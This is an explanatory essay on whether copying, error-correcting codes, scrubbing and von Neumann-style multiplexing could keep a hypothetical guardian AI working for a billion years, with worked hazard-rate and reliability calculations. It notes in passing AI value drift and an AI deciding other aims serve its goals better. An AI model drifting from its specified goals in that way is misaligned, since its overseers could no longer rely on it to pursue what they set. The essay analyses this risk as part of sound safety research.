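# Error correction and redundancy as ways to keep a guardian AI from failing over billions of years

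## The argument that copied goals could last a billion years

A guardian AI is a hypothetical advanced AI system with the permanent task of protecting humanity from catastrophe. The idea comes up in discussions of dangerous technology, where people worry that some future invention will let a small group, or a single mistake, kill everyone. They also worry that human institutions are too slow and short-lived to prevent this forever. A guardian AI seems like a solution because it would be capable and would never age or retire.

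The AI researcher Ben Goertzel described a related, earlier idea, the "AI Nanny", in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012). This system would have mildly superhuman intelligence and surveillance powers. It would hold back the singularity, the point at which machines leave human intelligence far behind, either forever or until people understand how to go through it well. LessWrong's *Nanny AI* allows for a term that is fixed, ends when certain conditions hold, or is permanent. A guardian AI serves permanently, which makes the engineering much harder, because a failure rate that is acceptable over fifty years could be hopeless over a billion.

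The proposed remedy is redundancy. The guardian keeps many complete copies of its stored data or running system, compares them, and repairs any that have gone wrong. Supporters point out that the chance of losing every copy falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. How much this helps depends on very small probabilities and on which kinds of failure the copies protect against.

### How small the failure rate has to be

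The hazard rate is the chance of failure per unit of time, given survival so far. Suppose it has the same value *h* every year. The guardian gets through one year with probability 1 − *h*, through two years with (1 − *h*)², and through *T* years with (1 − *h*)^*T*. For small *h* this is almost exactly

S(T) = exp(−hT)

where S(T) is the probability of surviving *T* years. The average lifetime is 1/*h*. Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, draws the gloomy conclusion: under any constant yearly risk, the probability of surviving forever is exactly zero.

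Because a billion years is finite, the yearly failure rate, *h*, can be above zero. For a 99% chance of surviving *T* years, *hT* has to equal −ln 0.99, which is about 0.01. Dividing by a billion years gives *h* ≈ 10⁻¹¹, or about 1 in 100 billion per year.

| Hazard rate per year | Average lifetime | Chance of surviving a million years | Chance of surviving a billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 years | about 1 in 22,000 | effectively zero |
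| 1 in a million | 1 million years | 37% | effectively zero |
| 1 in a billion | 1 billion years | 99.9% | 37% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 100 billion years | 99.999% | 99% |

A machine with an *average* lifetime of a billion years will probably not last a billion years. To have a 99% chance of lasting that long, it needs an average lifetime about seven times the present age of the universe.

*Until the stars burn out*, a LessWrong essay on how long an AI could hold the world in some fixed state, offers a rough guess for the yearly chance of such a state ending. Its range, roughly a 50% confidence interval, runs from 1 in a trillion to 1 in 100,000, which includes the hoped-for 1 in 100 billion. The pessimistic figure comes from the 99.999% availability that engineers aim for in telephone and computer systems, though the essay notes that this standard describes temporary outages, not permanent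 failure. The figure also covers only catastrophes, and the essay adds that it could be much higher if it allowed for the AI deciding that something else serves its goals better. At 1 in 100,000, the guardian would last 100,000 years on average, while at 1 in a trillion it would have a 99.9% chance of surviving a billion years. That range is too wide to settle the question, so a serious case for a billion-year guardian needs a mechanism that pushes *h* down.

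### Two meanings of exponential decay

Copying is such a mechanism, and *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) gives the basic formula. Let μ be the chance that one copy perishes in a given period. Suppose that the copies fail independently, so one failure doesn't change the chance of another, and that the system replaces every lost copy from a surviving one before the next period starts. Then all *N* copies perish in the same period with probability μ^*N*.

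If the yearly μ is 1 in 100, which is not very good, two copies bring the yearly chance of total loss to 1 in 10,000. Five bring it to 1 in 10 billion, and six to 1 in a trillion. Given the assumptions, the arithmetic is correct, and six copies would meet the billion-year target with a factor of ten to spare. It's easy to see why people find this convincing.

"Exponential decay" can mean two things here. The formula μ^*N* gives the failure probability over a fixed period, which falls exponentially *as copies are added*. A much stronger claim would be that the hazard rate falls *as time passes*, so that the guardian is safer in its millionth year than in its first. A fixed number of copies gives only the fixed-period result. Six copies produce a hazard of 1 in a trillion every year, including the five-billionth. The probability of surviving *T* years is then exp(−μ^*N* *T*), which still falls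 toward zero. It is 37% after a trillion years and about 1 in 22,000 after ten trillion.

Eubanks calculates the chance of surviving forever if the hazard falls every year. In this model, the probability of surviving the first year is *p*, and the probability of surviving year *t*, given survival until then, is *p* raised to the power *b*^(*t*−1), with *b* between 0 and 1. Each year's hazard is then *b* times the previous year's, the hazards add up to a finite total, and the chance of surviving forever is *p*^(1/(1−*b*)). With *b* = 0.6, the total risk over all time equals that of 2.5 years at the first year's rate, so if the first year is 99% safe, eternity is about 97.5% safe. The hazard only keeps falling like this if something keeps improving, for instance if the number of copies never stops growing. A large enough fixed number of copies might be enough for a guardian that has to last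 exactly a billion years, but not for a permanent one.

Both versions also depend heavily on the assumption that copies fail independently. Eubanks remarks that it is great to have three backup copies of your data, but not to keep them all in the same location. Suppose, for illustration, that you keep family photographs on three hard drives on one desk, and each drive has a 5% chance of failing in a year. If the drives fail independently, the chance of losing all three in the same year is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. Now suppose the house also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down that year, which would destroy all three drives at once. This is a common-cause failure, the failure of several copies through one shared event or defect. The yearly risk of losing all three is then about 1 in 900, nearly all of it from fire. A fourth drive on the desk would cut the risk from separate failures to 1 in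 160,000 but leave the risk from fire unchanged. Moving one of the drives to a friend's house across town would help far more.

### The argument in steps

In the *Most important century* series on his blog, Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, claimed there is a good chance that whatever comes to run the world this century will create highly stable civilisations lasting billions of years. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), he listed this step among the weakest in his case, called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and admitted that no in-depth technical report supported it. He cited instead the informal *Value lock-in notes* (2021), in which, by Karnofsky's account, the physicist Jess Riedel argues that digital error correction could reach quite extreme levels of stability. Karnofsky's main doubt was about competition, since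 a society with complete control over its own affairs can still be attacked from outside.

The argument about copying is part of *AGI and lock-in* (2022), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, which the research organisation Forethought released again as *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). The paper incorporates parts of an unfinished report by Riedel and treats the subject much more fully. It assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

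1. An institution can store complex goals digitally. Writing preserves too little for this: nobody can ask the authors of the Bible what they would have thought about a technology invented later. A stored mind could answer such questions. It might be an emulated human brain, or an AGI that has spent a long time learning what the founders meant and how they would treat edge cases.
2. The institution can correct small errors. If the data exist in several copies, the chance that random local damage changes the majority falls exponentially with the number of copies. Error-correcting codes, which add extra bits so that a reader can find and restore a limited number of wrong ones, do the same job more cheaply. For computation, the institution runs each part several times on different hardware and passes on the most common result.
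3. Distant copies survive local disasters. An earthquake under a data centre damages everything in it at once, and no code can repair that. But such events are rare and hard to miss, so the institution notices the loss and rebuilds the copy from another site.
4. Only a global catastrophe or intelligent action could therefore end the system.

The authors then try to reduce the risks that remain after step 4. They cite an estimate that natural disasters have a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of permanently ending human civilisation, which is about 1 in a million per year, or 100,000 times the target rate. They argue that an AI civilisation would survive most of these disasters, because asteroids and supervolcanoes do global damage mainly by blocking sunlight, and machines can run on nuclear power or stored energy. They also assume that an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance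 guards against intelligent enemies and can watch everyone else as closely as it needs to. Alien civilisations and the eventual exhaustion of usable resources remain exceptions.

Step 2 is standard engineering, and the paper states its conditions. The data must be digital, and errors must be independent to some degree. The paper treats independence as a fair assumption for small hardware errors but a bad one for anything larger, such as a meteor hitting the computer.

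In the online discussion of the report, one reader objected that, for any fixed amount of redundancy, the data will probably not survive a long enough period. Finnveden replied with a worked example in which one petabyte survived one billion years by a comfortable margin. That is a good answer for a billion years, but it doesn't answer the objection for anything meant to last forever. The same reader noted that a billion years may be only a small fraction of the possible future.

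The Forethought edition describes its arguments about preserving information and fending off disruption as solid. The authors are less sure that AI systems would stay faithful to the stored goals. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they can't identify and exclude every source of drift. They are most confident about millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation could manage that by stagnating completely. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. "More likely than not" is far below the 99% chance of success that someone might want from a guardian. The doubt is about whether such stability is possible at all, and it adds to whatever hazard rate the finished machine would have.

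The argument covers AI-run institutions with any goals, good or bad, and is not specific to guardians. The paper's examples include democratic decision-making, a ban on weapons of mass destruction, and permanent reverence for a particular religion. It argues that keeping such goals stable is feasible, and mostly leaves aside whether this is likely or desirable. It also warns that locking in badly chosen values could itself be an existential catastrophe. The argument can be applied to a guardian AI, but copying preserves flawed protective goals just as well as sound ones.

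The argument also applies less closely to a guardian AI than it appears to, because Finnveden and colleagues define success as the survival of the *institution*. Biological pandemics don't threaten the institution because its AI systems aren't biological, and it could survive a few years of darkness after an asteroid strike for a similar reason. A guardian's only job is to protect humans, so it would have failed if they starved during the darkness, even if every copy of it remained intact. Its hazard rate therefore has to include catastrophes that harm humans but not the machine.

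### Four things that can fail

Suppose the guardian's stored goals include an instruction to stop anyone from releasing an engineered pathogen. That instruction can fail in four different ways.

The stored bits can change when a cosmic ray flips one or an old drive loses its magnetism. The damaged copy then no longer matches the others, so the system can detect the damage and restore the correct version. The formula μ^*N* fits this case best.

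The guardian's computation can go wrong even when the bits storing its goals are intact. For example, a processor might make an arithmetic error while working out whether a laboratory is dangerous, so the guardian draws the wrong conclusion from a correctly preserved instruction. Running the same calculation on several machines and taking the majority answer helps, as long as the machines don't all make the same error.

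The system can lose what it needs to interpret the file even if every bit is unchanged and every processor works. Perhaps nothing can read the format any more, or perhaps after a million years of biotechnology the word "pathogen" no longer refers to what the founders meant. Comparing the copies won't reveal the problem, because they are all still identical.

Finally, the goals the system acts on can come to differ from the goals in the file, which is value drift. Finnveden and colleagues concede that error correction does not cover this. It guarantees that a machine stores data and executes programs correctly, but an AI that keeps learning about the world may change its aims even if it processes every step correctly. Finnveden describes the one case in which copying would be enough, where an AI's goals sit in a separate "values-file" that learning never alters. Storing that file redundantly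 would also preserve the goals the system pursues. Human values instead seem to be spread across many heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought, and Finnveden and colleagues think an AGI's values might be too.

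## Storing a goal specification without errors

The simplest way to protect a stored bit, a single 0 or 1, is to keep several copies and use the majority value. If three copies are 1, 1 and 0, the system reads the bit as 1 and changes the 0 to match. This works as long as fewer than half of the copies are wrong at the same time.

### Majority votes and checksums

Suppose the system keeps *N* copies of a bit, with *N* odd so that there are no ties. Each copy has probability *p* of being wrong when the system compares them, and the errors are independent. The majority is wrong if at least (*N* + 1)/2 copies are wrong, so

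P(wrong majority) = Σ C(N, k) p^k (1 − p)^(N−k), summed from k = (N + 1)/2 to k = N

where C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* copies out of *N*. If *p* is 1 in 100, three copies give a wrong majority about once in 3,400 tries, five about once in 100,000 and seven about once in 2.9 million. Each extra pair of copies cuts the risk by a factor of about 30.

To see why the chance of a wrong vote falls exponentially, take any one pattern of errors in which most copies are wrong. If *p* is below one half, that pattern has a probability of at most (*p*(1 − *p*))^(*N*/2). There are only 2^*N* possible patterns, so the chance of a wrong vote is at most (4*p*(1 − *p*))^(*N*/2). Since 4*p*(1 − *p*) is less than 1 whenever *p* is below one half, this bound shrinks exponentially as *N* grows. It shrinks slowly when *p* is close to one half. With *p* at 40%, three copies give the wrong answer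 35% of the time, and it takes about 101 copies to reduce that to 2%. When *p* is exactly one half, the vote is no more reliable than a single copy.

This protection is weaker than in the case covered by the formula μ^*N* for losing every copy, where one surviving copy was enough. That formula works when the system can tell which copies are good. It can easily detect a dead disk, but a 1 that has silently flipped to 0 looks exactly like a correct 0.

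A checksum is a short number that the system computes from a block of data and stores next to it. The system later recomputes the number, and a mismatch means that something has changed. A 32-bit checksum misses random damage only about once in 4 billion cases. It can't repair anything, but it identifies the bad copies, so the system needs only one good copy among *n* instead of a majority. If each copy has a 1 in 100 chance of damage, five copies with checksums all fail together once in 10 billion tries, while a majority vote among five bits without checksums fails once in 100,000.

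### Error-correcting codes

Full copies are an expensive way to fix a few flipped bits. The Hamming code, a standard small example, protects four data bits with only three extra ones. Number the seven positions 1 to 7, put the data in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, and choose the bits in positions 1, 2 and 4 so that each of these groups contains an even number of 1s:

- Check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
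- Check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

The data 1011 become 0110011. If position 6 flips, the result is 0110001. Check 1 is still even, but checks 2 and 4 are odd. Adding the numbers of the failed checks gives 2 + 4 = 6, the position of the error, so the reader flips that bit back. The encoded data take up 1.75 times the original storage, while three copies would take up 3 times the original.

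If two bits flip, the correction introduces a third error. For example, errors in positions 6 and 7 make only check 1 fail, so the reader wrongly flips position 1. An extra check bit over the whole block lets the reader detect a double error but not repair it. Much server memory uses a larger code of this type.

How well an error-correcting code works depends on the pattern of the damage. *Corrigendum to: A Systematic Study of DDR4 DRAM Faults in the Field* (Beigi, Cao and colleagues, 2024) gives corrected data on server memory from two manufacturers, in which about 23% of faults affected more than one bit. With a code that corrects single errors and detects double ones, the two manufacturers' chips had about 17 and 23 faults per chip per billion hours that caused uncorrectable errors. A stronger code called Chipkill, which can reconstruct the contents of one failed chip, reduced both rates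 to zero, because the study counted faults in one chip at a time.

How cheap can correction get? Claude Shannon's noisy-channel theorem gives the limit. If each stored bit flips independently with probability *p*, every physical bit can carry at most

C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of reliable information. At any storage rate below this capacity, there are codes that make the chance of error as small as you like, provided the blocks are long enough. With *p* at 1 in 100, the capacity is about 0.92, so in principle 9% extra storage is enough. Repetition needs ever more storage per bit to achieve the same thing.

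The theorem applies only if the noise's behavior is known and errors are independent or depend only on a limited stretch of earlier bits. It shows that good codes exist but not how to construct them, although Forethought notes that the best modern codes come close to the limit. It also covers only a single transmission, which for stored data means one period between repairs. A guardian that repairs its files every day for a billion years goes through 365 billion such periods, and the small chance of failure in each one adds up.

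### Why the data need regular checking

Codes and votes only help if the system uses them before too many errors build up. Scrubbing means regularly reading stored data, finding the errors and writing back the correct values. Without scrubbing, a file that nobody opens can accumulate errors for years.

*A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, by Baker, Shah and colleagues, calculates how much scrubbing, which means regularly checking stored data and repairing any faults, protects data on two mirrored disks. The paper separates visible faults, such as a disk crash, from latent faults, which nobody notices until something reads the affected data. In its example, latent faults were five times as common as visible ones and occurred 280,000 hours apart on average. Without scrubbing, the average time to data loss was 32 years, which means a 79% chance of losing data within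 50 years. Scrubbing three times a year raised the average to 6,129 years and cut the 50-year risk to 0.8%.

The disks are equally reliable in both cases, but scrubbing shortens the period in which a second fault can hit the remaining good copy. If faults arrive at random moments, the average delay before detection is half the interval between checks, or about two months here. The benefit depends on faults being independent. When Baker and colleagues assumed that one fault makes the next ten times as likely, the average time to data loss fell to 613 years.

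### One petabyte for a billion years

Finnveden's worked example combines voting with scrubbing. The store holds one petabyte (8 × 10¹⁵ bits). Each bit flips with probability 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per day, and once a day the system resets every group of copies to its majority value.

With one copy, the chance that a given bit never flips in a billion years is exp(−1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ × 365 × 10⁹), or 0.4%. A second flip undoes the first, so if flips in both directions are equally likely, the bit ends up right about half the time, which is no better than guessing.

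With three copies of each bit, the majority is wrong if two copies flip on the same day. The daily chance of this is about 3 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)², or 7 × 10⁻²². Over 365 billion days, that comes to roughly 2 in 10 billion for each bit, so about two million of the bits in a petabyte would still go wrong. Finnveden's figure of one million is close enough for a rough estimate.

With five copies of each bit, an error occurs only if three copies flip on the same day. There are ten ways to choose the three, so the daily chance is 10 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)³, or about 3 × 10⁻³². Multiplying by the number of days and the number of bits gives 0.0001 expected errors in the whole petabyte. The chance that every bit survives is therefore about 99.99%, as Finnveden calculated. The yearly hazard rate is about 1 in 10 trillion, a hundredth of the guardian's target of 1 in 100 billion.

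With five copies, the expected number of errors is proportional to the cube of the flip rate, the square of the reset interval, the size of the file, and the time it has to last. The flip rate therefore affects the number of errors more strongly than the reset interval does, and adding copies can compensate for a high flip rate or a long interval.

| Copies of each bit | Flip rate | Reset interval | Expected wrong bits in a billion years | Chance the whole petabyte is intact |
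|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Finnveden's | 1 day | 0.0001 | 99.99% |
| 5 | 10 times higher | 1 day | 0.1 | 91% |
| 5 | 100 times higher | 1 day | 99 | effectively zero |
| 5 | Finnveden's | 10 days | 0.01 | 99% |
| 5 | Finnveden's | 30 days | 0.09 | 92% |
| 5 | Finnveden's | 1 year | 13 | about 1 in 500,000 |
| 7 | 100 times higher | 1 day | 0.0000005 | 99.99995% |

Finnveden warns that very frequent resets could interfere with normal use of the computer, and that errors in the resetting could come to outnumber the bit flips. Schroeder, Pinheiro and Weber report in *DRAM Errors in the Wild* that Google's servers typically scrubbed one gigabyte of memory every 45 minutes. At that speed, even checking five petabytes once a day would take about 156,000 scrubbers working in parallel, which would require a large but feasible data centre.

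### What the redundancy costs

Finnveden's full proposal uses 25 times the original storage, because each of five separate sites holds a store five times the original size, in case a whole site is lost. A reader asked whether a civilisation that used 96% of its storage for redundancy would lose out to less careful rivals. Finnveden agreed that protecting every bit this way would be a big handicap, but said that only a few crucial files need it, such as the minds of a few decision-makers. Stability might also be an advantage, since random errors could split a civilisation into squabbling factions that a united enemy could easily conquer.

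The reader also wondered whether a civilisation without rivals might accept some drift in its values in exchange for ten times the usable storage. Finnveden thought most would not, because such a civilisation would be extremely rich anyway and could spare the storage to protect its values. The objection that error correction uses too much storage is weak for a guardian AI, because its goal specification is the sort of crucial file Finnveden had in mind.

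This scheme also uses much more storage than it needs to. A standard family of codes, called BCH codes, can correct any four flipped bits in a block of 4,096 bytes using only 8 extra bytes. With Finnveden's flip rate and a daily reset, the chance of losing even one block of the petabyte in a billion years would be about 1 in 50 billion. This is more reliable than keeping five copies of every bit, and it adds only 0.2% to the storage. The five sites would still be necessary, since no such code can restore a block after a fire, but total storage would drop from 25 times the original to just over 5.

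In 2012, Carl Shulman, one of Finnveden's co-authors, made a comparison with biology that also depends on error correction needing few resources. He was discussing whether self-replicating space probes would still carry out their founders' instructions after spreading across galaxies. In a passage that Remmelt quotes in a later online exchange, Shulman argued that living things introduce significant errors in every generation, while computers can compare redundant copies and use error-correcting codes. Meaningful mutations should therefore be many orders of magnitude rarer in the probes.

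Error correction can preserve stored data far more reliably than human reproduction preserves DNA. Human DNA picks up roughly one new mutation per 100 million letters in each generation. In Finnveden's five-copy scheme, the chance of a bit going wrong in 30 years is about 4 × 10⁻²⁸, more than 19 orders of magnitude lower. As Shulman later acknowledged, error-correcting codes don't protect against every change that learning could cause.

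### Whether real hardware behaves like this

Finnveden's flip rate has a rather weak source, an answer to a question that Harrison (2010) posted on the programming site Stack Overflow. The answer quotes Wikipedia, which cites IBM studies from the 1990s suggesting that cosmic rays cause one error per 256 megabytes of memory per month. Finnveden points out that this figure is for working memory, and that hardware designed for stability could probably have a much lower error rate.

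Schroeder and colleagues studied most of Google's servers over two and a half years and found 25,000 to 70,000 errors per billion hours for each megabit of memory. That is roughly 40 to 110 times Finnveden's rate, enough to leave between 6 and 140 wrong bits in the five-copy petabyte. If the errors were independent, this higher average rate would be easy to offset, because using seven copies would bring the risk of any wrong bit below one in a million.

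The clustering of errors is a more serious problem. In the Google data, a memory module that had an error one month was 35 to 228 times more likely to have one the next month than a module that hadn't. The most error-prone fifth of the affected modules produced over 94% of the errors. Schroeder and colleagues concluded that most errors came from physical defects, which keep corrupting the same places.

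*Unprotected Computing*, by Bautista-Gomez, Zyulkyarov and colleagues, reports a year-long scan of more than 900 small computers in Barcelona whose memory had no error correction. After excluding one obviously broken machine, they counted over 55,000 errors in 12,135 terabyte-hours, or 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit per day, which is almost exactly Finnveden's rate. This average is misleading, because one computer produced more than 50,000 of the errors, while all but three of the machines had fewer than 30 between them. Over 26,000 of the errors occurred at the same moment as others in the same machine. If all five copies of a bit were in that one bad computer, multiplying their separate error probabilities would make no sense. Storing the copies on different machines solves much of this problem, but it doesn't protect against causes that affect every machine.

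The source of the errors matters for the same reason. Stray particles hitting memory at random would produce scattered flips, which is close to what the formula assumes. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues suspected cosmic rays because errors affecting several bits peaked around noon. *DRAM Errors and Cosmic Rays* (Boixaderas, Bartolome and colleagues, 2024) compared the same data, plus two years of logs from a much larger supercomputer, with measurements of neutrons reaching the ground. The neutron counts didn't vary with the time of day, and the paper found no sign that cosmic rays influenced the errors. Both machines were about 100 metres above sea level, so the result might not hold at high altitude.

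Besides independence, the calculation assumes that the data are discrete. A memory cell whose charge has weakened slightly still reads as a 1, so the system can restore it to full strength, whereas a continuously varying quantity has no nearest correct value to return to. The calculation also assumes that the daily reset works, including the vote that decides what to write back, and that someone keeps replacing the hardware. Finnveden says that error correction won't help if an entire magnetic drive loses its magnetism. Rosenthal (2010) points out in *Bit Preservation* that copying data to new machines can also introduce errors.

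Rosenthal also shows why nobody could confirm the billion-year figure by experiment. His far easier target, a 50% chance of keeping one petabyte undamaged for a century, requires a bit to have a half-life of 8 × 10¹⁷ years, about 60 million times the age of the universe. If a system only just met this standard, you would expect to see about five flipped bits in a thousand petabytes over a year. A 99.99% chance over a billion years requires a half-life around 70 billion times longer. Estimates of such rates have to come from models, and Rosenthal argues that models which assume independent errors and faultless software give only the minimum rate of loss. Finnveden's 1 in 10,000 risk of a wrong bit is a minimum in that sense.

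## Computing reliably with unreliable parts

Protecting the stored goals does not protect the computations that use them. Majority voting can help there too, but the hardware that counts the votes can also fail.

In his Caltech lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1952) asked how a brain or a machine could give dependable answers if all of its parts, including those that correct errors, sometimes misfire. His machines are networks of gates, each of which takes a few on-or-off signals and produces one on-or-off output. Every time a gate operates, it has a probability *e* of producing the wrong output, independently of everything else in the machine.

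### How errors build up

Consider a gate whose output feeds back into its own input, so that it remembers one bit by passing it round and round. Let *r* be the probability that the bit is right after some number of cycles. After one more cycle, the bit is right if it was right and the gate worked, or if it was wrong and the gate misfired:

new r = (1 − e) r + e (1 − r)

If the bit starts out right, its chance of being right after *s* cycles is ½ + ½(1 − 2*e*)^*s*, which is very close to ½ + ½ exp(−2*es*) when *e* is small.

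Suppose a gate misfires only once in 10¹⁵ operations and runs a billion cycles a second. After 12 days, a bit it stores is right 57% of the time. After four months, the bit's advantage over a coin flip is about one in a billion. Von Neumann argued that the machine's output becomes more irrelevant than wrong, since a bit that is right half the time gives no information about what was stored.

*Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) describes the same decay as a loss of information. A gate with error rate *e* passes on at most a fraction (1 − 2*e*)² of the information it receives about an earlier signal. For a 1% error rate that is 96%, so a chain of 100 such gates passes on less than 2%. No later step can recover lost information. The machine therefore has to correct errors throughout the computation, while it still has several good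 versions of each signal to compare, rather than only at the end.

If a machine delivers its answer on a single line, one last gate drives that line, so the answer is wrong at least a fraction *e* of the time.

### A majority gate that can fail

The simplest error-correcting component is a majority gate, which takes three inputs and outputs the value that at least two of them share. If all three inputs should be the same and each is independently wrong with probability *x*, the majority is wrong with probability 3*x*² − 2*x*³.

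Now let the gate itself misfire with probability *e*. Its output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the gate works, or if the majority is right and the gate misfires. Adding the two cases gives

output error = e + (1 − 2e)(3x² − 2x³)

You can see what happens when a machine corrects a signal repeatedly by feeding the output error back in as the next input error. The table shows this for a fairly reliable gate starting with bad inputs and an unreliable gate starting with good ones.

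| Gate error rate | Initial input error | After 1 vote | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 11.2% | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.07% | 1.03% |
| 20% | 1% | 20.0% | 26.3% | 30.2% | 33.1% | 35.4% |

The good gate brings the error down to about 1.03% and holds it there indefinitely. With the bad gate, the error keeps climbing toward 50% even when the signal starts out nearly perfect.

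The levels at which the error stops changing are the fixed points of the formula. One of them is always *x* = ½. The other two are

x = ½ (1 ± √((1 − 6e)/(1 − 2e)))

and they exist only if *e* is below 1/6. The lower one is the level at which the error settles if the signal starts out better than a coin flip. For small *e* it is roughly *e* + 3*e*², so the voting removes nearly all of the inherited error and leaves only the gate's own.

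Why 1/6? Write the input error as ½ − *d*, where *d* is the signal's lead over a coin flip. Substituting this into the formula shows that one vote turns the lead *d* into

(1 − 2e)(1.5d − 2d³)

Voting can multiply a small lead by at most 1.5, and the gate's own noise then multiplies it by 1 − 2*e*. If *e* is 1/6, the second factor is 2/3, which cancels the gain, and the −2*d*³ term leaves the lead slightly smaller than it started. So when *e* is 1/6 or above, every vote shrinks the lead, whatever its size.

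### Why triplication is so expensive

A majority vote works when its inputs should agree, but the inputs to a computation often should differ. If a gate combines three different facts, an error in any one can change the result, and the output error can be as high as *e* + 3*x*. This is always more than *x*, so computing increases the error and voting reduces it again.

Von Neumann's proof alternates majority voting with computation. He builds three copies of a network up to its last layer, uses majority gates to combine their outputs, and feeds the results into the last layer. The scheme works if the error rate after voting and computing is no higher than it was before. For example, if each gate has an error rate of 0.41%, voting reduces a signal error rate of 2% to 0.53%, and the computing step raises it back to 2%. The cycle can then repeat for as many layers as the computation has.

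The condition for this is *e* + 3*f*(*x*) ≤ *x*, where *f*(*x*) is the output error of the majority gate. Some value of *x* satisfies it only if *e* is below 0.0073. This is far stricter than 1/6 because each vote now has to correct for errors in a computing step as well as its own. Voting several times in a row would relax the condition. *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas* (Hajek and Weller, 1991) puts the limit for repeated voting at 0.0947.

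The number of gates required is a much bigger problem than the error limit. Each layer needs three copies of everything before it, so the number of gates roughly triples with every layer. A computation with 160 layers, which von Neumann considered ordinary, needs about 3¹⁶⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁷⁶ gates, more than his estimate of the number of electrons in the universe. He called the procedure impractical.

### Multiplexing

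In his better scheme, multiplexing, each signal travels on a bundle of *N* lines that are never merged back into one. If at least 93% of the lines are on, the bundle means "on", and if at most 7% are on, it means "off". Anything in between counts as a malfunction. Since no single gate carries the answer, the last gate no longer limits reliability, although something still has to read the final bundle.

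Each operation has two stages.

1. The executive stage does the computing. *N* gates work side by side, with the first gate taking the first line of each input bundle, the second gate taking the second line, and so on. This stage spreads errors. Suppose the bundles have five lines and the stage takes a majority of three bundles. Two of them mean "on" but have one dead line each, in different places, and the third means "off". Only three of the five output lines will be on, so the share of wrong lines has doubled from 20% to 40%.
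2. The restoring stage repairs the bundle. It splits every line into three, shuffles all the branches, and feeds them in threes to *N* majority gates. If a fraction *a* of the lines was wrong, about 3*a*² − 2*a*³ are wrong afterwards, plus whatever the gates themselves add. A bundle with 10% of its lines wrong comes out with about 2.8% wrong.

The shuffle is essential because without it, the three branches of a line would all go to the same majority gate, which would receive three identical inputs and pass on any error in the line. The formula 3*a*² − 2*a*³ holds only if the three inputs come from lines that go wrong independently.

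Von Neumann calculated his figures for a machine built entirely from one type of gate, now called NAND, whose output is off only when both its inputs are on. Two further layers of NAND gates do the restoring, so each gate in the original design becomes 3*N* gates. This arrangement works only if *e* is below 0.0107. Above that, widening the bundles cannot reduce the risk of a malfunction below some fixed level.

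Below it, the risk falls exponentially. The share of wrong lines in a wide bundle stays close to its average, and its random variation shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*. At *e* = 0.005, a malfunction requires a deviation of about 0.062√*N* standard deviations, and the chance of that falls roughly as exp(−0.0019*N*). Von Neumann gave these figures for the chance of a malfunction in one multiplexed operation. Michael Godfrey, who prepared the 2010 edition of the lectures, recalculated them from von Neumann's own formula:

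| Lines per bundle | Von Neumann's figure | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 × 10⁻² | 3.0 × 10⁻² |
| 3,000 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5,000 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 25,000 | 1.2 × 10⁻²³ | 5.5 × 10⁻²³ |

The corrections look large in the last rows, but a few hundred extra lines would make up for them.

### A machine with 2,500 tubes

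Von Neumann applied this to a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating once every five microseconds. He wanted it to run for eight hours, on average, between errors. In that time the tubes perform

(2,500 ÷ 5) × 10⁶ × 8 × 3,600 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹³ operations

so each operation may fail with a probability of at most 7 × 10⁻¹⁴. By his table, this takes bundles of about 14,000 lines. If you widen the bundles by 25%, to 17,500 lines, the failure probability drops to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. That is about 1,600 times better, and the eight hours become nearly a year and a half.

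If someone kept replacing the tubes that burned out, the same machine would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations in a billion years. Extending von Neumann's table a little shows that it would need bundles of about 30,000 lines to have a 99% chance of running that long without a malfunction. This is only slightly more than twice the redundancy needed for eight hours. A machine that performed a trillion times as many operations would need about 14,000 more lines in each bundle.

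Von Neumann noticed the same thing in a rougher example. He treated the human nervous system as 10¹³ components that each act ten times a second, and calculated that going 10,000 years between serious errors would require *N* = 28,000 lines. He concluded that *N* hardly depends on the reliability required, within the range that matters to engineers or biologists.

Von Neumann's result is the best evidence so far for the billion-year argument, because it covers machines that compute and allows the parts that correct errors to fail as often as the rest. His method needs around 100 million tubes to do the work of 2,500, but he was assuming very unreliable components that fail once in every 200 operations.

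Better gates need much less redundancy. With the gate that misfires once in 10¹⁵ operations, bundles of three lines are enough if the machine votes after every operation. An executive gate's output can be wrong because either of its two inputs is wrong or because the gate itself misfires, so each line is wrong with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. The vote fails if two of the three lines are wrong, which has a probability of about 3 × (3 × 10⁻¹⁵)², or 2.7 × 10⁻²⁹. The chance that the 2,500-gate machine malfunctions at any point in the billion years is about 1 in 2,300.

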